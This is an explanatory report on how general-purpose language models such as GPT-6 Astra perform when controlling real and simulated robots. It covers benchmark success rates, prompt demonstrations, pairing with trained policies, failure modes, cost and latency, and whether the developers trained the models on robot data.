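General-purpose models cannot yet directly control balance and leg movements. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt to have Astra run a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model couldn't answer fast enough. The later Huxiu article gives 18.56 seconds for one answer, during which 928 commands would come due at that rate.

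A general-purpose model can struggle to control a robot even when it has time to plan. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, a team at the robot company Galbot paused the simulator while Astra planned a humanoid's walk through an obstacle course. For each half second of motion, Astra had to supply 1,625 mutually consistent numbers, such as joint positions and the speed of the body, which a trained controller then followed. Astra fell on its first attempt and hardly moved on the next three. On the fifth, after receiving a recording of walking from another course, it stayed upright for 30 seconds but ended 6.5 metres from the goal. A trained motion generator with the same controller reached the goal in 13 seconds.

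Astra had a similar problem controlling fingers. In five trials of turning a block in a simulated hand, it never dropped the block but turned it too slowly, and was on target 4% of the time, compared with 64% for a policy trained only for that task. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go and move while the others keep holding, and Astra mostly left the fingers where they were.

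Developers therefore often supply part of the skill. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report from the Chinese company SenseTime, describes tests of Astra with eight real robot set-ups. Astra failed all three attempts to grasp objects with a pair of many-jointed hands, but succeeded in all three after a person wrote scripts for closing the fingers. On a real Unitree humanoid, Astra chose walking and turning speeds, and the manufacturer's controller moved the legs. The robot reached its target in all three trials.

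### From blocks in bowls to plugs in sockets

RoboCurve, a start-up that tests language models on real robots, published some of the first measurements. It is the company behind the Inspect Robots software, according to Y Combinator. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Later real-robot tests show a similar pattern:

| Task for GPT-6 Astra on real robots | Successes | Source |
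|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 19 of 20 | Huxiu |
| Pick up and place rigid objects | 17 of 18 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Fold cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Drive around and search for things | 9 of 23 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Fit a round puzzle piece | 2 of 20 | Huxiu |
| Insert a plug | 0 of 11 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |

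None of the SenseTime trials in the table used demonstrations, although people gave the model written information about each robot, such as its joint limits and camera positions. Astra failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, but it may sometimes be able to do so. If its true success rate were 20%, it would fail 11 times in a row about 9% of the time. In experiments by Parés-Morlans and colleagues, π0.5, which was trained on demonstrations, inserted plugs between 30% and 57.5% of the time. The plugs and robots were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

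Zhou and colleagues also found simple pick-and-place reliable on a real arm, though overall success without demonstrations was 40% and some tasks failed every time. They built a simulated benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, in which the instructions are easy to understand but the movements are hard to carry out, because the robot has to shift and turn an object at the same time while keeping it aligned. Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time on this benchmark.

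A general model can far outperform trained policies when the difficulty lies mostly in understanding the instruction. Galbot's team tested several systems on ten simulated tasks from RoboLab, most of which required working out which object to move. Without having trained on these tasks, Astra completed 49 of 50 trials and π0.5 completed 18.

### Navigation with a different harness

Dai and colleagues measured 52% for Astra on R2R-CE, the benchmark for following directions through simulated homes, while Mistral's specially trained model reached 77%. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports a higher figure for Astra, with 39 successes in 50 episodes, or 78%. Astra received one forward camera view and no map or distances, and the software around it did no route planning.

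With only 50 episodes, the true rate could be from about 65% to 87%. Astra also took longer routes than Mistral's model, with a path-weighted score of 65% against 74%. Still, the gap Dai and colleagues found probably came largely from their software, which limited the number of steps and often blocked forward movement. On RxR, another set of directions, Astra succeeded in 46 of 50 episodes. LightNav-0, a model trained for navigation, succeeded in 36 of the same 50.

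Searching for an object without directions was harder. Astra found the right kind of object in 56% of episodes in one set of homes and 82% in another, but it took long detours, which lowered its path-weighted scores to 22% and 44%.

Fine-tuning on navigation data is no longer necessary for a high success rate in a simulator that pauses while the model computes, but fine-tuned models are still much faster.

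### Demonstrations in the prompt

"No added robot training" means users didn't change the model's weights. They often still gave it robot data by including demonstrations in the prompt or in files it could read.

Zhou and colleagues compared several forms of demonstration on five simulated tasks, with ten trials each:

| What Astra received from a demonstration | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
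| First and last images | 46% |
| A sequence of images | 64% |
| A written description of the steps | 78% |
| Recorded movements and a sequence of images | 82% |
| Recorded movements, images and description | 86% |

In one task, Astra without a demonstration kept trying to grasp a mug from above, but a microwave door got in the way. With the recorded movements, it turned the arm and approached from a different angle, adapting the recording to the new scene instead of replaying it. Images alone probably helped little because they show where the arm was but not how to get it there.

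SenseTime's team had Astra study a benchmark's training demonstrations before the test and write itself a package of notes, example movements, reference images and small programs. The team then froze the package and gave it to the model in every test episode. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, the package raised the success rate from 71% to 91%.

They also allowed up to ten times the usual number of movements. On RoboDojo, success roughly tripled to 81.9%, because Astra could detect a failed grasp and try again. On the LIBERO family of tasks, it passed 95%. These are the highest scores in the report, but a household robot wouldn't have the same conditions. A new task usually comes without demonstrations, and repeated attempts on a real robot can break things or overheat motors. A finger joint on one of the real robots reached 62 °C after repeated grasps.

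The notes also transferred poorly. RoboDojo's "Open" group has eight tasks, which *RoboDojo* (2026) describes as new goals that require skills from the training data in a different context. Astra had no demonstrations of these tasks and did worse on them than on any other group. So domain data still helps a strong general model considerably, much as worked examples helped GPT-3 choose valid household commands in 2022. This data can now be supplied in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

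### Sharing control with a trained policy

A user can also combine Astra with a VLA. SenseTime's team tested several ways of doing this on RoboDojo, with a version of π0.5 trained on the benchmark's demonstrations. These tests used the normal step limit.

| Arrangement | Success | Astra's tokens per episode | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – | – |
| Astra names subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 million | 7 million |
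| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million | 16 million |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million | 11 million |
| Astra with its notes from demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million | 32 million |
| Notes and review together | 54.2% | 19.3 million | 36 million |

The last column is the tokens divided by the success rate. The classic division of work, in the second row, did no better than the controller alone. Reviewing the movements themselves helped much more, because Astra could correct a reach heading for the wrong place.

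This differs from Anthropic's July results, in which every general model made a VLA worse at tasks the VLA had trained for. One possible reason is that Astra is better at judging movements. Another is that π0.5 was weak on RoboDojo, so a reviewer had few good movements to make worse.

Galbot's study suggests how the benefit depends on the policy's training. A simulated robot on wheels did 75 kitchen episodes, 25 in each group:

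| Kitchen tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps that π0.5 had trained on | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Longer tasks that π0.5 had trained on | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Longer tasks new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

On familiar single steps, the trained policy, π0.5, was a better controller than Astra, and adding Astra did not improve the total. On new combinations, Astra did better without π0.5. The groups are small, but the pattern is plausible, because a learned movement is useful when it fits the task and otherwise the model has to correct it. Astra also failed some tasks that π0.5 could do. For instance, π0.5 set up a coffee mug in three of five trials, while Astra failed all five, with or without π0.5.

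Adding the policy helped more with robot hands, where direct control is weakest. On ten tasks scored from 0 to 100, Astra alone averaged 17, π0.5 alone averaged 44 and the two together averaged 62. Astra supplied only 12% of the movements in the combined system, mostly to correct missed grasps or bad placements.

### Household chores for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a test for the models of November 2026. It followed the company's test with real robot arms. A language model controls a simulated Unitree humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes and may keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

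| Model | Average score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package in its way. Most models played a short melody on a toy piano correctly in most episodes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of playing the piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

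The conveyor result is impressive because fitting parts together had been a weakness. Playground also finds that performance on precision tasks improved sharply after September, following a year with no measurable progress. The laundry result is harder to explain by precision alone, because the robot has to get all of the cloth through a round opening while its own hands block the view.

### What the failures have in common

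Many failures happen when the cameras don't show something the robot needs for the task. One of SenseTime's tasks was to put a flower in a vase. On a robot with one arm, the wrist camera pointed down the stem and couldn't show the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, then completed the task. A policy trained on demonstrations would have had little chance to learn this, because people who steer a robot usually look at the scene directly rather than through its cameras.

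Touch sensors can supply some of the information that images lack. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five simulated contact tasks, with 100 trials for each kind of input. Astra succeeded in 14% of trials with ordinary images, 30% with added pictures from the touch sensors, and 50% when the software gave the forces as numbers in text. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a few relevant measurements help general models a great deal. The evidence on distance measurements is less clear. Astra succeeded in 19 of 40 trials with plain images, 24 with a tool that measured chosen points, and 27 with a full map of distances. The last two results are too close to show which method is better, but the map was of some use to Astra, whereas it had been nearly useless to the older models in Anthropic's tests.

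Astra also has trouble confirming that a task is done. In one simulated task, it took an overlap between a mug's handle and a peg in the camera image as proof that the mug was hanging, and the mug ended up on the table. In another, it had to form a rectangle from four puzzle pieces. When the episode didn't end after it reported success, it kept adjusting the pieces until it had pulled them apart. In a real kitchen, the model would not have had the useful hint that the episode was still running.

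The model also overlooks the robot's own body. When SenseTime's team asked a simulated robot to make breakfast in a one-bedroom flat, the robot opened the fridge with one arm but stood where the door blocked the other. It let go of the handle to reach inside, and the door swung shut. While tidying a desk, it moved a book correctly but pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. In a third episode, it left the fridge open for nearly eight minutes while carrying fruit to the table. The model seems to focus on the gripper and the current step. A test that checked only the final state would have missed the open fridge, because the door was closed by the end.

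In that flat, time kept passing while the model worked. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it only did so about 90 seconds later, when the egg was already charred. Most benchmarks don't show this kind of failure because they pause the simulator while the model works.

Other mistakes can't be undone, so extra attempts don't help. A spilled drink or a part dropped on the floor may end the task no matter how many steps remain.

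### Time and cost

The figures vary widely because tasks, software and accounting differ. SenseTime's team estimates a cost of about one dollar per million tokens, since most tokens are repeated history, which OpenAI charges less for. The table uses that estimate where the source gives only token counts.

| Task | Time | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tabletop task, GPT-6 Astra | – | $0.94 | Blanco |
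| Simple tabletop task, Claude Fable 5.1 | – | $2.12 | Blanco |
| Put an object in a container, real arms | – | about $5 | Toropov |
| Long simulated task (LIBERO-Long++) | nearly 1 hour | about $1 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Longer simulated task (LIBERO-Ultra-Long) | nearly 2 hours | about $9 | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Put a pen in a holder | 4 hours | $55 | Huxiu |
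| Hardest real-robot tasks, per success | about 30 minutes | $115 | Playground |

The first two rows show RoboCurve's figures, as reported in *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026). For comparison, Huxiu mentions a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load a part.

Computation takes nearly all of the time. On RoboDojo, the usual limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while Astra needed 55 minutes on average to choose the movements. For the Galbot humanoid's 30 seconds on the obstacle course, the 250 calls to the model took about 40 seconds each, or 2.8 hours in total.

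The last row comes from RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on real robots, where the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. The $115 per success includes the cost of failed attempts. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of one success is $c/p$, so an attempt costs about $0.1 \times 115 = 11.50$ dollars. A model that succeeded nine times in ten at the same price per attempt would need only about $13 per success. Playground projects roughly that success rate by late 2027 if the pace since September continues, and one success in four attempts if progress returns to its two-year average. The faster projection rests on only three months of data, but fewer failures could remove much of the cost even without cheaper or faster models.

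### What the laboratories trained on

Users of these models added no robot training, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have included robot data when they trained them. Neither company publishes its full training data. OpenAI's announcement attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which may or may not have included robot data. Anthropic wrote that the robotics progress up to Claude Opus 4.7 was "not the result of a concerted effort" to improve it. That statement came before Claude Fable 5.2, and it doesn't rule out some robot data in a very large training mixture.

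Playground looked for indirect evidence. Since language models mostly control robots by writing code, their robot ratings should rise with their coding ability. Across 21 models this was largely true, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Playground then drew a trend line through the 13 models released before October and compared newer ones with it. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the line and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above it. On the index's scale, these gaps multiply the odds of outscoring a rival by

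$$10^{382/400} \approx 9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{190/400} \approx 3.$$

Adding a measure of general intelligence to the comparison hardly changed the gaps. Two other new models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, are close to the line.

Playground believes that laboratories have been fine-tuning their models for robot use, but grants that its public results can't identify the cause. Its suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI employed robotics researchers throughout this period. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) reports that they joined divisions led by Mark Chen and Greg Brockman in November. But Fortune reported the move only four days before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so it probably came too late to explain that model.

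Other kinds of training could produce the same pattern. Astra's release videos showed it building three-dimensional models of a house and a car transmission, and Williams reports that this jump in spatial reasoning prompted people to try it on robots. Practice with design software, games or video could improve a model's ability to judge distance without any robot training. Coding benchmarks and general intelligence scores probably wouldn't reflect most of that improvement. To test this explanation, Playground would need to add a measure of spatial ability to its comparison.

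The dispute matters less for GPT-6 Astra, the September model. It scored 317 points below GPT-6.2 Astra and had a somewhat lower coding score, so it must have been at least 65 points above the trend. Earlier models normally varied from the trend by that much. Its ability to move an arm is therefore roughly what its coding ability would predict, though the other models on the trend line could also have been trained on robot data.

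If the laboratories did train their models on robot data, the 2022 judgement that sensorimotor work would need domain data and fine-tuning could still be right about the best models. The model's developer would have done that training instead of the robot's owner. That would be a large change for owners, because one model can then serve many robots. SenseTime's team used the same model on eight set-ups, from a single arm to a humanoid. A robot with an unusual body and a newly invented set of commands would be a stronger test, because no laboratory could have trained on it.

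### One model or several

Researchers disagree about whether such a model will eventually replace specialised controllers. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and producing actions. Progress since September supports this view, as does an Nvidia study described in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026). In that study, an agent running GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a simulated benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models.

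Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything. It is slow to react to sudden changes and far too large to run on board a robot, so Shen expects robots to still need a small local model in case the internet connection fails. The speed objection is the most likely to weaken, since a smaller model with the same abilities might answer in a fraction of a second. That would still be much slower than the 1,000 cycles a second at which some arms control torque. The connection problem remains as long as the model runs in a remote data centre. O'Shei considers the resulting delays and the risk of lost connections unacceptable in industry, and argues that the robot's own computer must run the control loops and safety functions whether or not it is online.

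According to O'Shei, MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake argues that robot companies working on factory floors gather physical data specific to each site, which general datasets can't reproduce. Astra improved considerably when it had demonstrations of the task, which partly supports his argument. The improvement also suggests that a company with such data could benefit from it without training its own model.

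General models can also help to build specialised ones. Huxiu describes an experiment in which Lingxiao Guo gave Astra camera footage and recorded movements from a real robot. The model calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene and estimated its physical properties to produce a simulation that could replay the robot's actions, including contact with objects. Developers could train a fast policy in such a simulation and then run it on the robot. The slow general model would run before the robot starts to move, so a delay of several hours would not matter.
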